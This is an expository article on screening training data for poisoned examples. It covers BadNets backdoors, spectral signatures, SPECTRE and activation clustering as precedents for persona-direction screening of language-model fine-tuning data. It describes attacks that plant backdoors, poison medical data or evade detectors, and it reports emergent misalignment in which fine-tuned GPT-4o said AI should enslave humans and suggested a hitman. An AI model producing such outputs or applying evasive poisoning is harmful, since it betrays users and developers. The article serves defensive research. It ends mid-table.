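# Spectral signatures and activation clustering as precedents for screening fine-tuning data with persona directions

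## Poisoned training data and hidden representations

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples so that a machine-learning model learns something its developer did not intend. One defence is to screen the data and remove the bad examples. In 2018 researchers proposed two methods that do this using a trained network's internal representations. Spectral signatures flags examples that lie far out along the direction in which a group's representations vary most, and activation clustering splits each class in two to look for a planted group. Since 2025 researchers have also screened training data for language models by scoring each example along a "persona direction", an internal direction tied to a character trait, such as malice or flattery, that the developer names in advance.

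### What a network computes on the way to an answer

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations that depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. For each example in the dataset, the training procedure uses a "loss function" to measure how far the network's output is from the desired one, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that distance. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers use it to teach a general model a task or a manner, and persona scoring is meant to help at this stage.

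A neural network computes in layers. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg write the output of layer *i* as *a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ). The layer multiplies the previous layer's output by the weights *w*ᵢ, adds the offsets *b*ᵢ and applies a fixed non-linear function φ to each result. The vector *a*ᵢ is the input's hidden representation at that layer, also called its activations. One late layer of the small digit-recognising network in *BadNets* produces 512 numbers for each image, while a large language model produces thousands at every layer for every word or fragment of a word. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning, but training tends to give similar vectors to inputs the network treats alike, which is why one might hope to find bad examples by examining the vectors.

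Suppose a layer represents each reply with two numbers, and the average representation is (4, 5) for a batch of rude replies and (1, 1) for polite ones. Subtracting the polite average from the rude one gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction **v** = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of any representation **a** onto **v** is the dot product **v**·**a** = 0.6*a*₁ + 0.8*a*₂. The rude average projects to 6.4 and the polite average to 1.4. A new reply at (3, 5) projects to 5.8, close to the rude average, so it looks rude. The simplest persona score has this form in the notation of *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026).

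A reply at (9, −4) projects to 5.4 − 3.2 = 2.2, close to the polite average, even though it lies about twice as far from either group as the groups lie from each other. It is unusual only in the direction at right angles to **v**, which projection discards. A search for outliers would probably catch this reply. But if half the batch were rude, no rude reply would be an outlier, while the projection would still rank the replies correctly.

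### The stop sign and the sticker

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants through training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. In the standard example, Gu and colleagues used a network that finds and classifies road signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera, and a set of 8,612 pictures of American signs. In separate versions, they pasted a yellow square, an image of a bomb or an image of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of the stop signs. They changed the label on those copies from "stop" to "speed limit" and trained the network on clean and altered pictures together.

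The three resulting networks misread between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. On clean signs the yellow-square network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network that Gu and colleagues had trained without the backdoor. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. For a harder test, they took a network that misread any stickered sign at random and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish road signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, so the backdoor had partly survived.

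*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) lists two basic goals for an attack of this kind. The attack must leave performance on ordinary inputs unchanged, and it must work reliably when the trigger is present. A developer who tests the model on held-out data will miss an attack that meets the first goal, because those inputs don't contain the trigger.

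Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a backdoored traffic-sign network that became active only when the sticker was present. The neurons were in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that scan the image for visual patterns. Both 2018 detectors rely on poisoned examples generally leaving some such trace in the hidden representations. But Gu and colleagues found theirs by comparing stickered inputs with clean ones, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do.

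Anyone who had looked through the sign data would have noticed stop signs with speed-limit labels. Guo and colleagues call this a corrupted-label attack and distinguish it from a clean-label attack, in which the attacker cannot change the labels and the poisoned pictures are labeled correctly. They also distinguish two meanings of poison rate, the share of the dataset and the share of the class, so two papers can report very different rates for the same attack. If an attacker tampers with 50 pictures, all in one class of 500 in a dataset of 5,000, the rate is 1% of the dataset and 10% of the class.

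### Bad data without a trigger

An attacker may want a model to be wrong about a whole subject, without needing a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (the word fragments that models read) with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. Those models still matched uncorrupted ones on the benchmarks routinely used for medical models. Ordinary testing can therefore miss poisoning without a trigger too, at least when the tests do not ask about what the attacker changed.

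Training data can also be bad without an attacker. Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from many separate collections, and each carries accidental patterns along with its intended lesson. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes these patterns as "often invisible to developers yet salient to models". If the prompts in a coding collection happen to use formal vocabulary, the model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. In one of the paper's cases, a user asked Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Outsiders can only guess at the cause in commercial models like Haiku 4.5 because they cannot see the training data. Tülu 3's developers released all of its training data, which allowed Murray and colleagues to trace several such failures to identifiable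 patterns in particular collections.

The difference matters for screening because a sticker gives every poisoned picture a feature that the clean pictures lack. Misinformation on a hundred medical topics may have no such specific feature in common, and an accidental pattern may run through thousands of individually harmless examples.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the interest in persona scoring comes from emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It can result from an attack or an accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security hole and no comment. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions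 unrelated to code, saying that AI should enslave humans or suggesting that a user tired of a husband consider a hitman. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. A later benchmark paper, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), tightens the definition by requiring that the increase in misalignment come from the fine-tuning, appear on prompts and in content outside the training domain, and be a genuine change in behaviour.

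*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment and found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Standard test questions can also miss it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversation. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when told to format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the training data, the model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The researchers had not planted a trigger, but diluting the insecure code had in effect turned the training context into one.

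Could a developer simply read the data? Sometimes, yes. A reviewer with security training would spot the insecure code. But the reviewer would be looking at faulty code, and nothing in it mentions enslaving anyone. Context matters as well: Betley and colleagues saw no such misalignment when they kept the same insecure answers and had the user ask for them, for instance for teaching purposes. (Dubiński and colleagues have since corrected this. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version is misaligned when the prompt contains cues from the training data.)

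Other data is harder to judge by reading it. Betley and colleagues had a model continue number sequences under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", deleted the instruction, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone. Although only some of the numbers were suggestive, such as 666 and 911, the result was again misalignment, strongest when the questions had the format of the training data. Subliminal learning is a related effect. A model prompted to be obsessed with cats generates number sequences, and a second model trained on them sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too, though the data never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes this set-up and attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights. If that is right, the danger is narrower than it first looked, though LoRA is a very common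 way to fine-tune.

Even when training examples are visibly bad, reading them is a poor way to tell which ones do the damage. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compares filtering bad-advice data by grades on a written rubric with filtering by estimated influence, meaning how much training on an example shifts the model's behaviour. The rubric's grades for wrongness and assertiveness correlated somewhat with influence, but filtering by influence worked better when the researchers retrained the models. The most influential examples also differed from model to model, so no one could predict them from the text alone.

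### How to grade a detector

Such a detector scores every example, and the developer flags those above a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of bad examples that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of good examples that are flagged. Suppose two bad examples score 9 and 6, and three good ones score 7, 3 and 2. A threshold of 5 flags both bad examples and one good one, for a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 33%. A threshold of 8 lowers these rates to 50% and 0%.

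AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The toy case has six pairs of one bad and one good example, and the bad one scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

AUC does not reflect how rare the bad examples are, and in practice they are usually rare. If 100 of 10,000 examples are bad, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate flags 90 bad examples and 495 good ones, so about 85% of what the developer discards is good. Losing 495 good examples may be acceptable, but the ten bad ones that remain may matter more, depending on how few an attack needs.

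All these measures require knowing which examples are bad. Kowal and colleagues knew, because they had built their datasets half from benign and half from misaligned examples, but they still found that some examples shifted a model's behaviour more than others. So they also removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured the trait again. This is slower, but it tests whether removing the examples reduces the trait, which is what a developer cares about.

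### What the attacker controls

Guo and colleagues sort backdoor attacks by how much of the training the attacker controls. Under full control, the attacker trains the model, for example as a cloud company the user has hired. The attacker can poison the data, choose the labels, and swap in a loss function designed to make the backdoor easier to plant, while the user can only test the finished model. *BadNets* assumes this situation, although its attack works mainly through poisoned data. Under partial control, the attacker can tamper with only some of the data, and an honest developer trains the model. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) describe how this usually happens in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*. Developers collect data from volunteers and the open internet, and some of it comes from people they have no reason to trust.

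Screening applies when an attacker has only partial control of training, since a user who never sees the training data cannot screen it. Attacks that hide poisoned examples by rewriting the loss function are therefore weaker evidence against screening, because someone who contributes only a few hundred bad examples cannot change the loss. Fine-tuning services fall in between, since the customer may control every example but no part of the training procedure, which the provider runs.

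In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. A detector tested only against attackers who didn't know about it has therefore not had a hard test. Accidental bad data, by contrast, is not designed to evade detection.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are eight years old, so researchers have had time to record what they caught and to build attacks against them. Persona scores are less than two years old, and most of the tests so far have come from people trying to make them work. Can we use the older detectors' record to judge how far to trust the newer scores?

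## Spectral signatures: outliers along the direction of greatest variation

When an attacker pastes a trigger onto pictures of planes and labels them "bird", the bird class contains thousands of real birds and a few hundred planes. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed finding the planes by their combined effect on the class's hidden representations. If the planes' vectors are similar and all lie to one side of the birds', they increase the class's variation in that direction, and standard linear algebra can find the direction of greatest variation. The paper assumes an attacker who sees all the data and knows the network's design and training procedure, but only partly controls training.

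### The algorithm

The defender needs the suspect data and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples a class might contain.

1. Train a network on all the data, poisoned examples included.
2. For each class, run every training example through the network and record its hidden representation at one of the late layers.
3. Centre the class by subtracting its average representation from each example's.
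4. Find the unit-length direction **v** along which the centred representations vary most. In the language of linear algebra, **v** is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation per row.
5. Give each example an outlier score, the square of its centred representation's projection onto **v**.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples in the class, 1.5 times as many as the assumed upper limit.
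7. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

For example, a class might have ten pictures, each represented by two numbers. Two clean pictures sit at each of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two poisoned ones sit at (0, 10). The class average is (0, 2). After centring, the pictures vary far more vertically than horizontally (a variance of 16.4 against 0.4), so **v** is (0, 1). The poisoned pictures each score 8² = 64, and the clean ones score 9, 4 or 1. A defender who guesses that two pictures are poisoned removes the three highest-scoring pictures, which are both poisoned ones and one clean one.

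If the defender allows for 250 poisoned examples, the method removes 1.5 times that number, or 375. If the attacker has added 500, at least 125 stay in even when the ranking is perfect. A guess that is too high removes more clean data, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose and the algorithm trims all of them. With ten classes and an upper limit of 500, it discards 7,500 examples, of which at least 7,000 are clean. The algorithm has no way to detect that a dataset contains no poison, so it removes just as many examples from a clean one.

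### Why a planted group shows up

The argument depends on how the clean and poisoned representations within a class combine. The poison rate within the class is *e*, the means of the clean and poisoned representations are **c** and **p**, and the difference between the means is **d** = **c** − **p**. For any unit-length direction, a group's covariance matrix gives the variance of its vectors' projections onto that direction. The clean group has covariance matrix *C*, and the poisoned group has covariance matrix *P*.

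The mean of the whole class is **m** = (1 − *e*)**c** + *e***p**. Subtracting shows that **c** − **m** = *e***d** and **p** − **m** = −(1 − *e*)**d**. So the clean mean lies a little way from the class mean, and the poisoned mean lies further out on the other side. Measured around **m** and not around its own mean, the clean group's spread is *C* + *e*²**dd**ᵀ, and the poisoned group's is *P* + (1 − *e*)²**dd**ᵀ. Here **dd**ᵀ is the outer product of **d** with itself, a matrix that contributes a variance of (**u**·**d**)² along any unit direction **u**. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives the covariance of the whole class:

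(1 − *e*)*C* + *eP* + [(1 − *e*)*e*² + *e*(1 − *e*)²]**dd**ᵀ

The bracket simplifies to *e*(1 − *e*), because *e* and 1 − *e* sum to 1. The planted group therefore adds *e*(1 − *e*)**dd**ᵀ to the ordinary variation and adds most along **d**, the line that joins the two means. In the ten-picture class this extra variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 10² = 16, out of a total of 16.4.

This is an instance of a general fact in robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive corrupted data. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) explains that outliers that look ordinary individually can still bias the average together. But a group that shifts the average far enough in some direction must also create unusually large variance in that direction. A defender can look for this variance without knowing anything about the trigger.

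How large must the gap be? Tran and colleagues state a condition as a lemma. Suppose that *e* is below one half and that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

|**d**|² ≥ 6σ²/*e*

then some threshold on the distance from the class mean along **v** separates the groups, in the sense that less than a share *e* of the clean examples lies beyond it and less than a share *e* of the poisoned examples lies within it. With σ² = 1 and a poison rate of 10%, the gap must be at least √60, or about 7.7. At 1% it must be at least √600, or about 24.5. In both cases the planted group's extra variance comes to between five and six times the ordinary variance, so what the lemma really demands is that the poison dominate the spread of the class. A rarer group has to sit further out to do that.

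The proof has two parts. The first shows that when the gap is this large, **v** must point roughly along **d**, with the squared projection of **d** onto **v** at least two thirds of |**d**|². The second uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and limits the share of points more than *t* from their mean to σ²/*t*². When σ = 1, that limit is 10% at a *t* of about 3.2. If the gap is 7.7, the group means are at least 6.3 apart along **v**, about twice 3.2, so most of one group is roughly separated from most of the other. Tran and colleagues call the constants somewhat arbitrary, and in a version for finite datasets the 6 becomes a 10.

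The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method worked well in the paper's own experiment even though the condition wasn't met. Adding 500 planes to the bird class, for a total of 5,500 pictures, moved its average representation by 6.194. That shift equals *e*|**d**|, so the gap was about 68. The clean birds' variance in their most variable direction works out at about 285, for which the lemma requires a gap of about 137. The actual gap was half that, yet the method removed all but 7 of the planes. This isn't surprising, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, and σ² has to cover the direction in which the birds vary most, even if they vary much less along the line to the planes. A failed condition is therefore only weak evidence that the method will fail.

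The score also stops working if the poisoning rate is too high. The clean mean lies *e*|**d**| from the class mean and the poisoned mean lies (1 − *e*)|**d**| from it. When half the class is poisoned, these distances are equal, and a score that measures only distance from the class mean can't tell the groups apart, however large the gap between them. This seems to have happened in Tamang (2026), *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*. Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of a 50,000-image dataset with a small white square, assigning all the poisoned images to one class, and the spectral score's AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.811 to 0.545. The backdoor was certainly present at the highest rate, where the trigger worked 97.2% of the time. Tamang doesn't explain the drop, but the target class had only 5,000 images of its own, so a third of it was poisoned at the 5%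 rate and half at the 10% rate. At 10%, the class mean falls midway between the groups, so we would expect an AUC near 0.5.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images each. They used a ResNet, a common design for image classifiers. To plant a backdoor, they added 250 or 500 images from one class to another, the target class, and marked each with a single pixel, an X or an L. The mark's position and colour stayed the same throughout the attack. They measured attack success as the share of 1,000 marked test images that the network assigned to the target class.

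With 500 marked planes labeled as birds in the training data, the network classified 89.8% of marked test planes as birds. After removal and retraining, that rate fell to 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. The full results cover 18 backdoors, each tested with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. The method removed every poisoned image in 20 of those 36 runs, and in all 36 the attack success rate after retraining was within 1.5 percentage points of the clean network's error rate. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92.2% and 93.1%, about the same as a clean network's, so discarding many clean images did little visible harm.

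The weakest case was the same plane-to-bird backdoor with only 250 poisoned images. The method left 57 of the 250 poisoned planes in the data, but retraining still cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, presumably because 57 planes with one odd pixel are too few to plant the backdoor again. This may not hold for other triggers. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor that worked 85.6% of the time with just 62 poisoned images, by first altering the images so that they were hard to classify without the trigger.

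In the seven of the 36 runs where the trigger worked less than 90% of the time, between 1 and 57 poisoned images survived the removal. In the other 29, at most 4 survived in each. In these tests, the better a network had learned the backdoor, the more visible the poisoned images were in its representations.

Singular values measure how stretched a set of vectors is along each of its main directions. For the clean birds, the top three were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. With the planes added, they were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The new second and third values nearly match the old first and second, which suggests that the planes added a new top direction and the birds' natural variation moved down one place. Adding marked cars to the cats had the same effect, raising the top value from 1,017 to 1,884. Two simpler statistics, vector length and projection onto a random direction, worked less well because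 their values for clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily.

A class can also vary a lot without being poisoned. To test this case, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets". They then planted backdoors in both directions, with marked cars labelled as pets and marked pets labelled as cars. The method removed every marked car from the pets in all eight runs and left at most 6 marked pets among the cars. This is reassuring, but cats and dogs are similar, so merging them is a mild test of variety. They also repeated the main experiment on VGG, an older network design, with 500 poisoned images because 250 often failed to plant the backdoor. In the worst run, 23 poisoned images remained after filtering.

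### Training strengthens the trigger's signal

When Tran and colleagues applied the method directly to the images' pixels, the signal was too weak to detect, even after they switched off the random flips and shifts that move a trigger around during training. Changing one pixel barely alters a photograph, and photographs of birds already differ greatly from each other.

A plane labelled "bird" looks like a plane except for the marked pixel, so during training the network can fit the label only by detecting that pixel and weighting it heavily enough to override everything that indicates a plane. The same adjustment works for all the marked planes, so by the late layers their representations share a large component that no real bird has. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) gives much the same explanation, that a backdoored model tends to learn an excessively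 strong trigger signal, which overrides the picture's real content.

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained with and without labels on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. It tested two kinds of backdoor, one with wrong labels and one with correct labels on altered pictures. The poisoned images formed their own cluster in networks trained with the labels, but lay close to the other images of their true class when the networks were trained by self-supervised learning, which ignores labels. The evidence is two-dimensional maps of the representations, which can distort distances. The self-supervised procedure also distorts its training images strongly enough to damage a trigger, so the missing labels may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the result agrees with the failure on raw pixels, and Huang and colleagues used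 it to build a defence in which the main body of the network learns without labels so that no backdoor forms there.

A defender can screen the poisoned data only after a network has trained on it, and a network that has not learned the backdoor may show no signature. Ordinary training tends to amplify the backdoor's signal but does not have to, since a network could classify marked planes as birds without representing them differently from real birds. Later attackers have deliberately exploited this possibility.

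### SPECTRE: correcting for ordinary variation

Hayase and colleagues reran the 2018 method and got much less consistent results. They marked trucks with a single pixel and labelled them as deer, again in CIFAR-10, and compared the method with their own refinement, SPECTRE. Each method removed 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had added.

| Poisoned images added | Attack success with no defence | Poisoned images that spectral signatures removed | Attack success afterwards | Poisoned images that SPECTRE removed | Attack success afterwards |
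|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older method removed only clean images of deer, which raised the share of poison in the remaining data, and the backdoor was stronger after retraining. In nine other pairings of source and target class, with 500 poisoned images each, it removed between 195 and 491 of them. The lowest count was for cars labelled as horses, where the trigger worked 96.3% of the time. An effective backdoor therefore does not always leave a trace that the method can find, although the 2018 runs suggested that it would.

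The method can miss poison because it assumes that **v** points towards it. Suppose that clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and that 5% of the class is poisoned and sits 5 units higher than the rest. The poison raises the vertical variance from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 25, or about 2.2, but the horizontal variance is 100. So **v** points horizontally, and the poisoned examples look ordinary along it even though they lie five standard deviations above the clean ones. Hayase and colleagues found that the poison in real networks commonly differs from clean data along such low-variance directions.

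Rescaling the data fixes this. Dividing each coordinate by the clean data's standard deviation along that axis makes the sideways variance 1 and leaves the up-and-down variance at 2.2, so **v** now points toward the poison. Statisticians call rescaling "whitening" when it gives the data a variance of 1 in every direction. But the defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so they can't simply measure their covariance. SPECTRE handles this in three steps.

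SPECTRE first reduces each representation to the *k* directions in which the class varies most. The representations have 4,096 dimensions and each class has only about 5,000 images, far too few for a reliable covariance estimate when some of the images are poisoned. The right *k* differs between attacks. A small *k* can leave out the direction that contains the poison, while too large a *k* adds directions where the clean data has many extreme values. SPECTRE therefore tries many values. For each one, it rescales the data using the examples it did not remove, then it picks the *k* that gives the strongest outliers. Across the attacks that Hayase and colleagues tested, this method removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. A fixed *k* of 20 removed none in its worst case.

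SPECTRE next makes a robust estimate of the clean mean and covariance by repeatedly discarding points that make the variance implausibly large for well-behaved data. It then whitens the whole class with this estimate. Whitening with the ordinary covariance would shrink the extra variance that the poison causes, because that covariance already includes it. When Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on 125 single-pixel poisoned images, it removed 124 with the robust covariance, 51 with the ordinary one, and none without whitening.

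The last step is a score that looks at more than one direction. Dong and colleagues had devised it under the name quantum entropy (QUE) scoring. Their concern was that outliers may lie in several directions at once, while a score along **v** alone sees only one. In SPECTRE's version, the score of a whitened vector **h** is

**h**ᵀ*Q***h** / trace(*Q*), with *Q* = exp(α(*S* − *I*)/(‖*S*‖ − 1))

where *S* is the covariance of the whitened data, ‖*S*‖ is its largest variance in any direction, *I* is the identity matrix and trace(*Q*) is the sum of *Q*'s diagonal entries. The number α sets how strongly the score favours the most stretched directions. At α = 0 it is the vector's average squared length, which treats all directions alike. As α grows without limit it becomes the squared projection onto the single top direction, as in the 2018 method. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout. In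 one attack with 500 poisoned images, scoring along the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, even after whitening, and α = 4 left none.

SPECTRE can also use these scores to guess which class the attacker targeted. It runs the procedure on every class and picks the one with the highest average score. This identified the right class in every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time, so the defender doesn't have to remove examples from the other nine classes.

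Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) later supplied a guarantee for this kind of filter in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. They assume that clean and poisoned representations each follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in many dimensions), and they measure the gap between the groups after whitening. Under these assumptions, the gap needs to grow only like the square root of log(1/*e*), apart from a small term for the poisoned group's own spread. When the rate falls from 10% to 1%, the required gap grows by a factor of about 1.4, compared with about 3.2 under the 2018 lemma. However, real representations are not exactly Gaussian, and the number of examples the theorem needs grows with the square of the dimension and the cube of 1/*e*.

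SPECTRE also fails on some attacks. Hayase and colleagues tried one that divides the poisoned images among three trigger pixels and shows all three together at test time. With 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed only one of the dogs labelled as cats and none of the deer labelled as cars. The researchers suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned representations at an earlier layer than the one they examined.

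A filter that removes nearly all the poisoned data may still fail if training continues over many rounds. Wang and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on data that they keep to themselves. Each round of filtering lets a little poison through, and over many rounds the model learns the backdoor. In their test on handwritten characters, with 15% of the participants malicious, the trigger eventually worked 99% of the time on a model protected by SPECTRE's filter. Tran and colleagues retrained their model only once after filtering, so the 57 poisoned plane images that remained had just one round to affect it.

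## Activation clustering: splitting each class in two

Spectral signatures gives each example an outlier score and removes a preset quota of examples, whether or not the class contains poison. Activation clustering, which appeared in the same month of 2018, splits each class into two groups and tests whether one of them is poison.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that a network can reach the same answer for different reasons. A backdoored sign classifier labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker on it "speed limit". It responds to speed-limit features in the first and to stop-sign features plus the sticker in the second, so the two should produce different activations. The researchers also wanted a defence that needs no trusted data, which can be hard to collect.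 An earlier proposal had needed 10,000 to 60,000 verified images for a simple digit-reading task.

### From activations to two clusters

1. Train a network on all the data, poisoned examples included.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
3. Group the examples by the class that the network predicts for them.
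4. Reduce each activation vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis.
5. Split each group in two with 2-means clustering.
6. Test whether either cluster is poisoned.

Grouping examples by prediction is nearly the same as grouping them by label, because a network that has fitted its training data predicts the labeled class for almost every example, including poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer because doing so improved detection on handwritten digits. They suspect that earlier layers, which respond to simple visual features, mostly add noise.

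The fourth step reduces the number of dimensions because distances become less informative as that number grows, and near and far points end up almost equally far away. Independent component analysis looks for directions along which the data vary independently. It worked better than principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and the results were about the same with 6, 10 or 14 components. Chen and colleagues don't explain the advantage. One possible reason is that independent component analysis usually whitens the data first, as SPECTRE does.

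To run 2-means, the defender picks two starting centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. In the earlier example, eight clean pictures lie around the origin and two poisoned ones lie at (0, 10). The procedure puts the eight in one cluster and the two in the other, and the defender doesn't have to guess how many were poisoned. If we delete the two poisoned pictures and run it again, it splits the eight clean ones into two clusters of four. Because 2-means always splits a clean class too, the defender needs a way to tell a real division from an arbitrary one.

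### Three tests for a poisoned cluster

Of Chen and colleagues' tests, exclusionary reclassification takes the most compute. The defender removes a suspect cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed examples. If they are ordinary speed-limit signs, the new network should recognise them because it was trained on the rest of the class. If they are stickered stop signs, it should classify them as stop signs because it never learned to associate the sticker with speed limits. The score is the number of removed examples classified under their training label, divided by the number classified as the most common other class. A cluster of 100 in which 5 are classified as speed limits and 90 as stop signs scores about 0.06. Chen and colleagues suggest treating any cluster that scores below 1 as poisoned, in which case the most common other class also shows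 where the poison came from.

Comparing cluster sizes takes almost no compute. In the activation clustering experiments, 2-means put more than 99% of the poisoned examples in a different cluster from the clean ones, so a class with 15% poison splits about 15/85, while clean classes tended to split more evenly. A defender who believes that an attacker could have poisoned at most a certain share of a class can therefore distrust any cluster smaller than that share.

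The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, and the class's score is the average over all its points. Scores range from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the points lie near the border between clusters. The score is about 0.89 for the ten pictures and about 0.45 for the eight clean ones split in half. Real activations give much lower values. Chen and colleagues suggest calling a class poisoned above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, or comparing it with trusted clean data if the defender has some.

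### Digits, road signs and film reviews

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in the corner of some images and raised their labels by one, so that marked 3s were labelled "4" and marked 9s were labelled "0". With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, which is worse than the 90% a defender would have got by flagging nothing. Among images labelled "1", the raw-pixel clusters found almost none of the poison. When a third of each class was poisoned, clustering the raw pixels sorted 90.8% correctly, presumably because so many wrong digits form a visible group of their own.

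For road signs they used LISA, a set of video frames from American cars. They cropped the signs from the frames, sorted them into five classes, and repeated the stop-sign attack from *BadNets*. Clustering separated the poisoned signs perfectly at poison rates of 15% and 33%. They couldn't plant the backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so they couldn't test clustering on harder cases. For text, they added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and labelled them negative. Clustering was again 100% accurate with 10% of the negative class poisoned.

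These are high poison rates. Tran and colleagues planted most of their backdoors with about 5% of a class, and Hayase and colleagues succeeded with 62 images. Tamang has since tested clustering at a lower rate on small chest X-rays. Poisoning 1% of that dataset meant poisoning about 4% of the target class, and clustering flagged 99.6% of the poisoned X-rays. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the dataset meant poisoning about 9% of the target class, and clustering flagged 91.6% of the poisoned images.

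Chen and colleagues also checked whether natural variety within a class would mislead the method. They merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with marked 4s, 5s and 6s, so 2-means could have split the class by digit or by source of poison. Accuracy was 99.9%. It was 100% when they poisoned the warning signs with both stop signs and speed limits, in a class that already included pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and road dips. The merged digits differ from each other more visibly than the cats and dogs that Tran and colleagues combined, so this is a somewhat harder test of variety.

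A person can check the resulting clusters. For images, Chen and colleagues averaged the pictures in each cluster, and the average of one cluster labelled "0" looked like a 9. For the reviews, they listed the most typical words in each cluster. The larger cluster, with 4,798 reviews, had words such as "bad", "dull" and "never", while the smaller one, with 479, had "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature.

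Once the poison is found, the defender can delete it and retrain, or give the poisoned examples their true labels and continue training. In a digit network with a third of its data poisoned, continued training took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. Error rates fell from between 31% and 35% in every class to at most 1.6%. Relabelling requires knowing the source class, which the retraining test identifies.

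### Where the tests blur

The near-perfect accuracies measure how well 2-means separates poisoned from clean data when a class contains poison. For the separate problem of deciding whether a class contains any, Chen and colleagues compared the three tests on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. A selection of the results shows where the tests that need less computation have trouble.

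| Class | Poisoned share | Split by 2-means | Silhouette score | Retraining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
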